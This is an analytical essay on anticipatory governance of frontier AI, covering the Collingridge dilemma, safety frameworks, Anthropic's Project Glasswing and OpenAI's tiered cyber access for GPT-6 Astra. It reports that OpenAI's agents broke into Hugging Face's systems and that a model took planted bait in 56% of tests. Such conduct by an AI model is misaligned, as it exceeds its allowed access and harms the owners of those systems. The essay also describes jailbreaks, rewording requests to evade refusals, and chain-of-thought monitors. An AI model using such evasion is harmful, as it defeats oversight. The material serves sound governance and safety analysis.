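# Anticipatory governance of frontier AI: developers and their partners as managers of risk before harm occurs

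## What anticipatory governance means

Anticipatory governance is the practice of organising foresight, consultation and decisions so that people act on a technology's harms before they occur. The term grew out of research on nanotechnology and work on long-range planning in government, and scholars have since applied it to climate policy and artificial intelligence. "Governance" here includes the role of companies, laboratories, standards bodies and citizens as well as public authorities, and much of the argument about AI concerns how large a share each should have.

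Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models and have also done much of the work of anticipating their risks. They publish safety frameworks, which are policies linking levels of dangerous capability to tests, safeguards and release decisions. Some also run restricted-access programmes, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which give a model only to vetted users for stated purposes. A company that does all this acts as a risk manager. It identifies a risk, judges whether the risk is acceptable and chooses the measures against it. These tasks could also be divided, with a regulator deciding how much risk is acceptable and the company finding the dangers and fixing them.

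### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained in 1980 why acting early is hard. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

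*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why a technology can be hard to control by the time its effects are known. A new technology changes quickly, and its effects show only after firms have sold it widely in products and people have changed their habits around them. By then, owners and customers depend on the technology and will fight to keep it. The article adds that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and easy for particular people to claim, while its harms tend to be delayed and shared. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began cleaning them up.

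Some risky technologies have been controlled successfully, contrary to the starkest reading of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civil aviation among the successes and, more controversially, civilian nuclear power. Engineers built several layers of safety into these systems. Technically competent organisations ran them, and the hazards were confined to a fairly small number of facilities or to highly standardised designs, so operators could apply lessons from one failure to the rest. Other risks proved manageable because the technology was new but the harm was familiar, as when a new engine emits pollutants that chemists already understand. According to the article, the hard cases are those where harm arises in a new way, where its size depends on how people respond, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities.

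Frontier AI fits the article's description of a technology that is hard to govern fairly well, although the article deals mainly with environmental and safety risks. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and its effects depend on who uses it. It resembles nuclear power in one respect, since a few technically skilled organisations build the leading models, but that advantage lasts only until others catch up. The article's optimism is also conditional, because letting control lag behind a technology and then catch up counts as success only where the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible.

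Collingridge thought society should act without waiting for better knowledge. As Genus and Stirling explain, he wanted people to make decisions they could correct later and to keep several technical options open so that they would not come to depend on any one. By that standard, a staged release of an AI model has some merit because the developer can withdraw access, though nobody can recall copies that outsiders have already downloaded.

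According to Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma*, the consequences of a technology may at first be unknown to everyone, or known only to the people closely involved in developing it. In the second case, developers have a real claim to do the early work on risk, but everyone else depends on what they choose to disclose.

### From nanotechnology and government planning

The phrase "anticipatory governance" hardly appears in the literature before 2001, according to *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010), which connects it with the futurist Alvin Toffler's "anticipatory democracy". The idea took hold in American nanotechnology. A 2003 federal law required the federal nanotechnology programme to bring societal concerns into its research and seek regular public input, and the National Science Foundation then funded a centre at Arizona State University,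 where Guston worked, to study how to do this. Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008) set out the idea in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, a chapter in a handbook of science and technology studies. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) quotes their description of it as the ability to "collectively imagine, critique, and thereby shape" the issues that new technologies raise.

Guston defines anticipatory governance as a capacity, extended throughout society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". His later article, *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), keeps that wording. The quoted phrase implies a deadline, reflecting Collingridge's dilemma that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and hard to control once the technology is established.

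The capacity has three parts, and the Arizona centre tried each of them. One is foresight, which means setting out several plausible futures for people to discuss. Guston insists that this is different from prediction, citing the Latin roots of "anticipate", which mean taking something into possession beforehand. In one exercise, the centre built scenarios with a laboratory designing a device to scan blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appear, and the researchers changed the focus of their work as a result.

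Engagement means a two-way exchange between researchers and the public. In 2008 the centre ran a National Citizens' Technology Forum in six places across the United States, where lay people deliberated on nanotechnology and human enhancement. Guston took the forum as proof that ordinary citizens can make discerning judgements about an emerging technology. Integration means that social scientists work alongside natural scientists and engineers. The centre co-ordinated twenty such studies in laboratories in North America, Western Europe and East Asia, and typically found that the scientists reflected more on their choices and changed some of their practices.

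Barben and colleagues held that these capacities have to operate together. In Guston's examples, citizens need scenarios before they can deliberate about the future, and a social scientist in a laboratory needs to know what the public values. One weakness of the evidence is that it consists largely of the centre's reports on its own projects. Guston concedes that the centre demonstrated the methods without putting them fully into operation, and he asks who would run a citizens' forum to influence policy directly. In his 2014 article, he answers critics who thought nanotechnology too indistinct to govern and the public too ignorant of it to help. Other critics complained that working so close to the scientists made the social scientists complicit in scientific hubris. That complaint would apply more strongly to a programme run by the technology's developers.

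Leon Fuerth, a professor of international affairs, uses the same term but focuses on government. *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (Fuerth, 2009) builds on concepts he had been teaching under the name "forward engagement". Muiderman (2022), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Sustainable Futures*, quotes his definition of anticipatory governance as a system of institutions, rules and norms that uses foresight, networks and feedback to reduce risk. Fuerth wanted a government that could mobilise all its departments, detect its errors sooner and spread what works. He therefore relies on good planning by the state, whereas Guston relies on deliberation across society.

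### Four approaches, and the one that companies resemble

Muiderman and three co-authors reviewed 144 articles on governing the future, most of them about climate and sustainability, and found four broad approaches. They present these as ideal types, since real projects often mix them and the same tool, such as a set of scenarios, can serve more than one.

| Approach | View of the future | What people do now | Aim |
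|---|---|---|---|
| Probable futures | Experts can partly know it and estimate how likely each outcome is | Plan and set strategy | Reduce future risk |
| Plausible futures | Many outcomes are possible and nobody can rank them reliably | Build preparedness across society, with public deliberation | Steer through uncertainty |
| Pluralistic futures | Different groups imagine different worlds | Bring people together to imagine and pursue alternatives | Create new and transformed futures |
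| Performative futures | Every claim about it has political effects today | Examine whose choices and interests the claims favour | Expose those effects |

Company risk management in frontier AI resembles the approach built on probable futures. The developer's specialists assess which dangerous abilities a model is likely to have and how likely misuse is, and they plan measures to reduce the risk. Muiderman does not discuss AI companies, so the comparison extends her scheme. It is also inexact, because Fuerth, a main source for this approach, had governments in mind as the planners. A restricted-access programme also has a little in common with the approach built on plausible futures, since it is meant to prepare defenders for attacks that nobody can forecast in detail.

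The company version most plainly leaves out the public. Muiderman observes that lay people often have a limited role in the probable-futures approach. Scholars who work with plausible futures, by contrast, hold that only broad deliberation can legitimately settle which futures deserve attention. A developer may consult its partners, the organisations it admits to a restricted-access programme or engages to test a model before release. But the developer chooses them, mostly for their expertise or for the systems they defend. A patient whose hospital records are stored on one of those systems has an interest in the outcome but takes no part in the discussion.

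In practice, anticipatory governance also tends to omit the choice of direction. Genus and Stirling warn that responsible innovation, a close relative of anticipatory governance, can shrink to deciding how to carry out a course that powerful organisations have already chosen. A developer's safety staff may ask under what conditions to release a model, but by the time the tests begin, the company has usually answered the larger question of whether anyone should build it. Scholars of performative futures would add that a developer that forecasts a dangerous capability and presents itself as the body best able to contain it is making a political claim, even if the forecast is correct.

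Adding a consultation would not necessarily fix this. Muiderman studied foresight projects in West Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Central America. Most combined several approaches, but the resulting policies were rather technocratic and geared to prediction. Organisers often fitted participants' visions into existing policy frameworks without opening those frameworks to question. The projects dealt with climate and food, and most involved public bodies. A company under commercial pressure would not obviously find it easier to let outsiders change its plans.

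### The OECD's account for AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has applied the idea to AI. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) divides anticipatory governance into five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. The framework is mainly for governments but also addresses innovators and society at large.

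Strategic intelligence is the element closest to what AI companies do when they test for danger. It includes watching for weak signals and tracking events as they happen. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, for example, uses machine learning to find and classify reports of AI-related harm in the international press. Perset and colleagues admit that relying on press reports probably makes the record incomplete and perhaps unrepresentative. Strategic intelligence also includes longer-range foresight. An OECD expert group identified 38 potential future risks, 21 benefits and 66 possible policy responses. Its highest-priority risks include races between developers that lead to too little investment in safety, and the concentration of power in a few companies or countries. A company cannot easily manage either risk alone, since its own conduct is part of the risk.

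The OECD distinguishes three levels of engagement. Informing people means giving them accurate and timely information. Consulting them means asking for their views, though the body that asks usually keeps the final decision. Collaborating means sharing the decision with them. These levels are useful for judging what companies offer. A developer that publishes test results is informing the public, and one that invites comments from partners and then decides for itself is consulting them. Perset and colleagues add that public consultation is worth holding only where people can still influence the outcome and the leadership intends to consider what they say.

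Agile regulation means rules that authorities can test and revise. One instrument is the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator waives some legal requirements for selected firms, typically for about six months, so that they can try out a product and the regulator can learn whether the law needs changing. As part of agile regulation, the OECD also expects companies to examine likely harms, design safeguards and consult representatives of the communities affected, because companies can address risks most easily at the earliest stages of development. It treats principles and codes of conduct as a complement to formal regulation. The OECD's account mostly surveys its own initiatives, so it gives a fair picture of what anticipatory governance for AI would contain but little evidence that the measures work.

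### Precaution, liability and the force of law

People often confuse anticipatory governance with the precautionary principle, which concerns what to do when the evidence is incomplete. In the principle's usual form, uncertainty about a serious harm does not justify delaying measures against it. Stronger versions require whoever wants to introduce a technology to show that it is safe enough. Anticipatory governance contains no such default, and a foresight exercise can end in a decision to go ahead at full speed. Guston places anticipatory governance between "doing" and "banning", the two simple positions he saw dominating debates about new technologies. His example of banning was the calls for a moratorium in nanotechnology.

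Liability applies after the harm, when a court orders whoever was responsible to pay. The prospect of paying can also make a company careful beforehand, but this deterrent weakens if victims cannot trace their loss to the company or if the loss is larger than the company could pay. Guston lists liability among the options between going ahead with a technology and banning it, along with licences, standards, testing regimes and codes of conduct. Anticipatory governance can therefore use liability, but it is a poor substitute for the other tools where the damage would be irreversible.

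These tools differ in legal force. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law specifically penalizes it for breaking. A company that breaks one may still lose customers and staff, and general laws against misleading the public may apply. A binding rule is a legal duty that an authority or court can enforce. The G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI is voluntary, while the European Union's AI Act is binding.

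Whether a measure is voluntary or legally binding doesn't determine how demanding it is or who writes its content. A company can promise more than any statute requires, and a legal duty can be so mild that every company already meets it. A law may also let a developer set its own standard by requiring it to follow a safety policy that it wrote itself.

### Who estimates the probability

A simple rule from decision theory shows what is at stake in the choice of risk manager. Let *p* be the probability that releasing a model now leads to a certain harm, *L* the size of the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of delaying release until the danger has passed. The expected loss is *p* × *L*, and the rule is to act early, here by waiting, if

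*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a developer has a model that could help criminals attack payment systems, and a successful attack would cost $10 billion. Holding the model back while banks repair their software would cost $100 million in lost sales and lost benefits to customers. If the probability of an attack is 2%, the expected loss is $200 million and the rule favours waiting. If it is 0.5%, the expected loss is $50 million and the rule favours release. At 1%, the expected loss equals the cost of waiting.

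The model and the banks are the same in both calculations. Two competent analysts could easily differ by that much over an event that has never happened, because they have no past cases to count. Whoever supplies the number therefore largely makes the decision. An outsider who checks only whether the company applied its rule correctly would approve either result. Scholars who work with plausible futures would doubt that a figure such as 0.5% means much at all, which is a reason to prefer decisions that remain easy to reverse. Under a strong version of the precautionary principle, the developer would have to wait in both cases until it could show that the risk was low.

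The rule also rests on two unstated assumptions. The first is that waiting removes the danger entirely. If the repairs would only halve a 2% risk, waiting would save $100 million in expected losses and cost the same amount, so neither choice would be better. The second is that whoever applies the rule counts everyone's losses. If a developer accepted the 2% estimate but expected to bear only $1 billion of the $10 billion loss, with banks and their customers bearing the rest, its own expected loss would be $20 million. That is less than the $100 million cost of waiting, so it would release the model unless the law or its own conscience made it count the other $9 billion.

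## How developers and partners manage risk before release

Safety frameworks start from what a model can do, which is easier to establish than the probability of a harm. Staff can test a model's capabilities before release, and the developer can decide in advance how to respond to each result. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the levels of ability that worried it, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

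### The steps from a named risk to release

The developer begins by listing the dangers it will track. OpenAI's list includes biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and the ability of AI to improve itself. The developer does not test for dangers it leaves off the list. Some dangers, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, could hardly appear on it because they do not show up in a test of a single model.

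For each danger, the developer sets one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. OpenAI has a High and a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a High model as one that can either write working remote attacks on well-defended systems, using flaws unknown to the systems' makers, or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. The definition contains no numbers, so staff have to decide which systems count as well defended and how much help is meaningful, and careful people could disagree.

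Staff then test the model. Automated benchmarks score it on a fixed set of tasks, and security experts try to get it to break into real software in a closed environment. A poor result may mean that the model is weak, or that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools, so the developer has to judge how much effort to put into testing. OpenAI has allowed for some of this uncertainty by planning as though each new model could reach High. Outsiders also run tests when the developer gives them access. For example, OpenAI gave a cybersecurity model called GPT-5.4-Cyber to government bodies in the US and UK, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Institute, so that they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

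Developers use the results to choose safeguards. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, restrict who may use it, or run classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers and block some of them. Stricter settings stop more attacks but also block more legitimate work. This trade-off is especially awkward in cybersecurity, because a criminal and a tester working for the intended victim may type the same request. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes one way to sort such requests. The company blocked ransomware development and mass data theft, and users could not apply for an exemption. It also blocked the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), but professionals could apply to have that block lifted.

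When deciding on release, the developer can offer the model to everyone, give it only to vetted users or keep it in-house. OpenAI's standard, as stated in *Path to Astra* (2026), is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Someone therefore has to estimate how much risk remains and decide whether it is small enough. This requires judging how likely harm is, which the capability threshold seemed to make unnecessary, and the judgment is usually made without a numerical estimate.

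After release, the developer monitors how people use the model, which requires keeping some record of their requests. Anthropic keeps data from its most capable cyber models for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Staff must distinguish patterns that look like preparation for an attack from those that look like ordinary security work. They can then close an account or tighten a classifier, provided the model runs on servers the company controls.

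### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI tried an early form of this in 2019, before it had a framework or any thresholds. In February it announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text, but held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). The company feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a 124-million-parameter version immediately, a 355-million version in May, a 774-million version in August and the full model in November. Between releases, a few universities studied the larger versions under agreements with the company, and OpenAI looked for signs of misuse. In November it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

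That outcome is equally consistent with a careful release and with a model that was never very dangerous, as many critics said at the time. The delay also depended on nobody else building the same model. In August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full version, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy. OpenAI also let people download each version it released, whereas the companies' current programmes keep the model on servers, so a developer can cut off a user who should not have been given access.

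### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, also delays a wider release, but in this case the developer gave the full model to organisations that could use the delay to repair software. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, is a general-purpose system that Anthropic had trained but not released. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. Mythos Preview found nearly all of the flaws, and wrote many of the exploits for them, without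 human guidance.

Anthropic withheld the model because attackers could have used it in the same way. The company did not think anyone had safeguards that could reliably stop them, and planned to test new ones on a less dangerous model first. In its announcement, Anthropic based the decision on what the model had done and did not name a capability threshold it had crossed. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, although the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel had patched the flaws it described in detail. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* noted that some observers suspected the caution was partly marketing, though that would not mean the model was safe.

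#### Partners and money

Anthropic chose the partners and named 11 at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, bringing the total to about 50. The argument for starting with these organisations is that a repair to a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so they had a commercial interest in the programme as well as a defensive one.

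Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which pay for running the model. Participants would then pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. At those prices, $100 million in credits would buy 800 billion tokens if partners spent them only on output. The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since it supplies the service itself. Its cash donations were much smaller, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

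#### Uses, security and confidentiality

Partners could scan their own software and open-source software that others maintain. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in source code, examine finished programs without access to the source code, secure laptops and servers, and carry out penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system). It also expected them to share lessons with one another "to the extent they're able", which left each partner to decide how much to share. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and any repairs it could disclose.

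The agreements also contained confidentiality terms, which at first appeared to leave it to Anthropic to publish the partners' findings. In May the company loosened the terms so that partners could tell each other, outside companies, governments, the press and the public about threats they discovered. ITPro, citing Reuters, quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the partners had asked for confidentiality. That is plausible, since few companies want outsiders to know about flaws in their products. The change still mattered because the original terms could have delayed warnings by making partners go through Anthropic to reach a company that needed to fix a flaw.

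#### Disclosure and repair

Publishing a software flaw too early helps attackers, but never publishing it leaves users unaware that they need to update. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it follows the software industry's usual compromise. The finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it. For many flaws that were still open in April, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that can later prove what the company knew without revealing it now.

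For open-source software, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces a reported flaw, reassesses how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists, and then writes to the maintainers. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked for the reports without this check. Others asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and by late May finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them.

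#### The June expansion

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from over 15 countries, including more from the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also gave a clearer criterion for admission, that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it received access.

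Anthropic made both the estimate and the choice, though it had consulted existing partners, maintainers and the US government. The company seems to have recognised the difficulty, since in April it had suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to do such work. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, far more than it could select individually.

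### One model in two versions

A week later Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for the general public. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), its safeguards block some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The pairing continued in later releases, and Anthropic states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model.

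Anthropic announced Fable on 9 June, only a week after writing, on 2 June, that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. The earlier statement probably referred to safeguards precise enough to tell defenders from attackers, whereas Fable used less precise ones. The company later described Fable as a broad release that blocked "dual-use" cyber work, which could serve attack or defence. Defenders who needed help with such work therefore still had to apply for it.

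Selling two versions lets the developer earn money from a dangerous model's harmless abilities, but it also gives the public access to that model through Fable. Most outsiders had no access to Mythos Preview, whereas only safeguards keep Fable users from the model's full cyber abilities. Vetting Mythos users does not help if someone bypasses those safeguards.

In August Anthropic added an arrangement between the two. According to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the greatest danger comes from letting a person give the model instructions directly. Security firms would therefore run Mythos 5 inside their own products, and customers would receive only the result, such as a patch or an alert. Anthropic's own scanning product, Claude Security, began working this way immediately. A person has to approve every patch before anyone applies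 it.

### Applying to Anthropic

By May Anthropic had also started the Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply to use models with some safeguards relaxed. It first covered the public Opus and Sonnet models at a single level of access. On 6 October Anthropic divided it into three tiers, added Mythos models and announced that Glasswing members would move to the highest tier. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* let those members keep their existing access on the same terms.

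The checks become stricter with each tier. An individual applying for the lowest tier shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants to write exploits must produce evidence such as a recognised accreditation, and its staff must work on devices the firm controls. According to a December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier in two days and the middle tier in two weeks. It sets no target for the highest tier because it reviews each of those applications with the US government.

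Applicants attest to much of this security themselves. Anthropic enforces some of it technically, for example by switching off access for an organisation that has added too many users, but it relies largely on the applicant's word for background checks on employees. Every tier forbids extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. Using the access for paying customers requires separate approval.

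Anthropic can refuse access on fairly broad grounds. It considers whether it can confirm who an organisation is, where it operates and whether someone might compel it to hand over its access. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants may apply again after seven days.

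### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started with a wider group than Anthropic. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added higher levels of access for people who could show that they were defenders (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). In April the company said it was opening the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). Anthropic was then admitting about 50 organisations because of the software they maintained, while OpenAI's main test was whether it could verify the user's identity.

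In May OpenAI introduced Daybreak, a broader cyber defence programme, and in August it split the programme into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders and offers the company's specialised cyber models in Daybreak Red. OpenAI said Blue has safeguards "tailored to authorized defensive security work", while Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described it as a general model without its system-level cyber guardrails. Defenders had complained that leading models refused too many of their requests. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the company also offers $1 billion in credits, ten times the sum for Glasswing.

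| Tier | Who can have it | Main work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
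| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved users, with extra approval for the newest cyber model | Authorised penetration testing, confirming and writing exploits |

OpenAI attaches contract terms to the application form for Trusted Access. Customers may use the access only for legitimate, defensive and authorised work by their own staff. They may not share login credentials, and they need written consent before they resell the capabilities. They must tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect misuse. OpenAI can suspend a customer at its sole discretion, without a refund.

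If someone uses the credentials in breach of the terms, the customer must also cover what OpenAI owes to third parties as a result, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to accept that clause. Teams on the separate government tier may not use it for offensive operations. The contract gives the customer a strong reason to be careful, though a victim of an attack is not a party to it.

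### Astra, from threshold to tiered access

OpenAI published its reasoning about its model GPT-6 Astra before releasing it, so the case shows how the steps fit together. The threshold at issue was Critical, which a model reaches if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The second is to devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

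On 6 August 2026 OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out that Astra met the definition, and the company said so publicly the next day. Although nobody had yet established that it did, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls as a precaution. It also set up monitors to read the model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces as it works) and interrupt dangerous activity.

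The next few weeks of testing showed why scores alone were not enough. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model writes exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. Staff therefore assembled 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

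On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. The evidence was strong but did not exactly match the definition, which refers to "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels". The expert tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system, so staff had to judge that success there would carry over to other targets. A company eager to avoid the delay could have read the definition more narrowly and kept the model at High.

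The safeguards had to cover two dangers: misuse of Astra by criminals and harmful actions the model might take on its own. To test the safeguards against misuse, OpenAI tried a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on classifiers and account monitoring to catch the roughly one in twelve that Astra didn't refuse. The refusal rate also depends on which jailbreaks OpenAI thought to include.

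For the other danger, OpenAI based a test on an earlier incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testers gave models very hard tasks and left bait in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model might behave differently in a situation its developer has not thought to simulate.

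OpenAI judged these protections sufficient for release and varied access by user. Under the September plan, the public would get Astra with full safeguards, while a small group of testers would get its advanced cyber functions, followed by Daybreak Blue. A later OpenAI table shows narrower access, with Astra refusing less in Daybreak Red but keeping its standard safeguards in Blue unless the user's organisation is also approved for Red. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), the company added GPT-6 Cyber in November, a specialised model that needs its own approval and that OpenAI says beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse.

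Monitoring also affects people whose work is unrelated to security. OpenAI warned that the system might mistake ordinary work for misuse, especially when an agent runs for a long time. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that when an action is flagged, a user of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may have to review it, while a task running through the API stops.

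### Who does what

The contracts mainly protect the model. They require partners to secure their access and use it as agreed, and they let the developer revoke it. Much of what would help the public, such as repairing flaws quickly and sharing what partners learn, is expected but not required by contract. Software maintainers, who perhaps have the hardest job, may not have signed a contract at all. Governments test models and help vet some users. They can also use legal powers, as the US government did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

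| Who | What they do | Contractual duties | Expected, but not by contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sets thresholds, tests the model, chooses safeguards and partners, monitors use | Confidentiality terms in Glasswing agreements; the other published terms mostly give it powers | Reporting publicly on what it learns; keeping to the disclosure periods |
| Partner | Scans and repairs its own software and some open-source software | Using access only as agreed, guarding credentials, meeting security conditions; for OpenAI's customers, reporting suspected misuse | Fixing flaws promptly; sharing lessons with others |
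| Outside tester | Evaluates the model, or checks the flaws it finds | Whatever its own agreement with the developer contains | Following the security controls the developer recommends |
| Software maintainer | Confirms a reported flaw and writes the patch | None, unless it has also joined a programme | Patching before the details come out; telling users to update |
| Government | Tests some models; in the US, helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest tier | The programme's terms, when a government team is itself a customer | Giving developers its evaluations and advice |

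## The case for leaving the lead with developers

Developers already set the thresholds, run most of the tests and choose the partners. Many people think the company that builds a model should keep managing its risks, while governments help with testing and pursue criminals who misuse the model, and courts and customers deal with careless companies. Those who broadly hold this view include the companies themselves, the Trump administration and analysts at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington.

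Those who would leave the lead with developers prefer safeguards that companies design themselves, but they disagree about how much law to add. President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Cato analyst Londoño would accept a light-touch federal law that addresses core concerns without sacrificing innovation. Londoño's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) adds that such a law should override state rules, because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing.

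### What developers know

A developer's staff can discover a model's dangerous abilities before outsiders can, because they can test unreleased versions and talk to the people who trained them. If whoever learns of a danger first is best placed to limit it, and outsiders cannot learn of it as early or as well, the developer should lead. Trump made the point about outsiders in September 2026. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

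The claim about timing is sound. OpenAI's own staff, for example, were the first to suspect that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber abilities. The claim that the models are too complex for any outsider to examine is weaker. Government evaluators in the US and UK have tested OpenAI's models, and the agreement Trump had just signed when he spoke asks each company to bring in an outside auditor, who could do nothing useful if the claim were true.

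Executives also don't always act on what their staff know. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. The fact that a company knows first is also a good reason to make it report what it finds, but it doesn't settle who should then decide what to do.

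Those who would leave the lead with developers can answer that better internal organisation would close the gap. The September agreement includes a separate internal team to check the safeguards and a board committee to hear its reports, so that an executive in a hurry cannot block a warning. That would help if the committee's members, whom the company appoints, were willing to stop a release.

### How fast they can act

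A developer that runs a model on its own servers can tighten a classifier or close an account without asking anyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, explains in a report on its members' safeguards that people get round a model's refusals by rewording a harmful request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps, and that developers patch these weaknesses as they come to light. A regulator that had to approve each patch would leave the weakness open while it deliberated. The case for company leadership therefore assumes that threats change within days and that only the developer can respond that quickly.

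Neither premise always holds. A developer cannot patch copies of a model that people have downloaded. Governments can also move quickly, as the order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed, whether or not the decision was right.

A more serious difficulty is that a company can loosen its safeguards as fast as it can tighten them, and its competitors give it reasons to. OpenAI itself raised this objection in *Cooperation on safety*, which describes a collective action problem in which every company would prefer to release safe systems, but many believe they can't risk it because a rival might reach the market first. OpenAI answered that developers can compete and still take proper precautions, and that each is more likely to take them if it is confident the others will.

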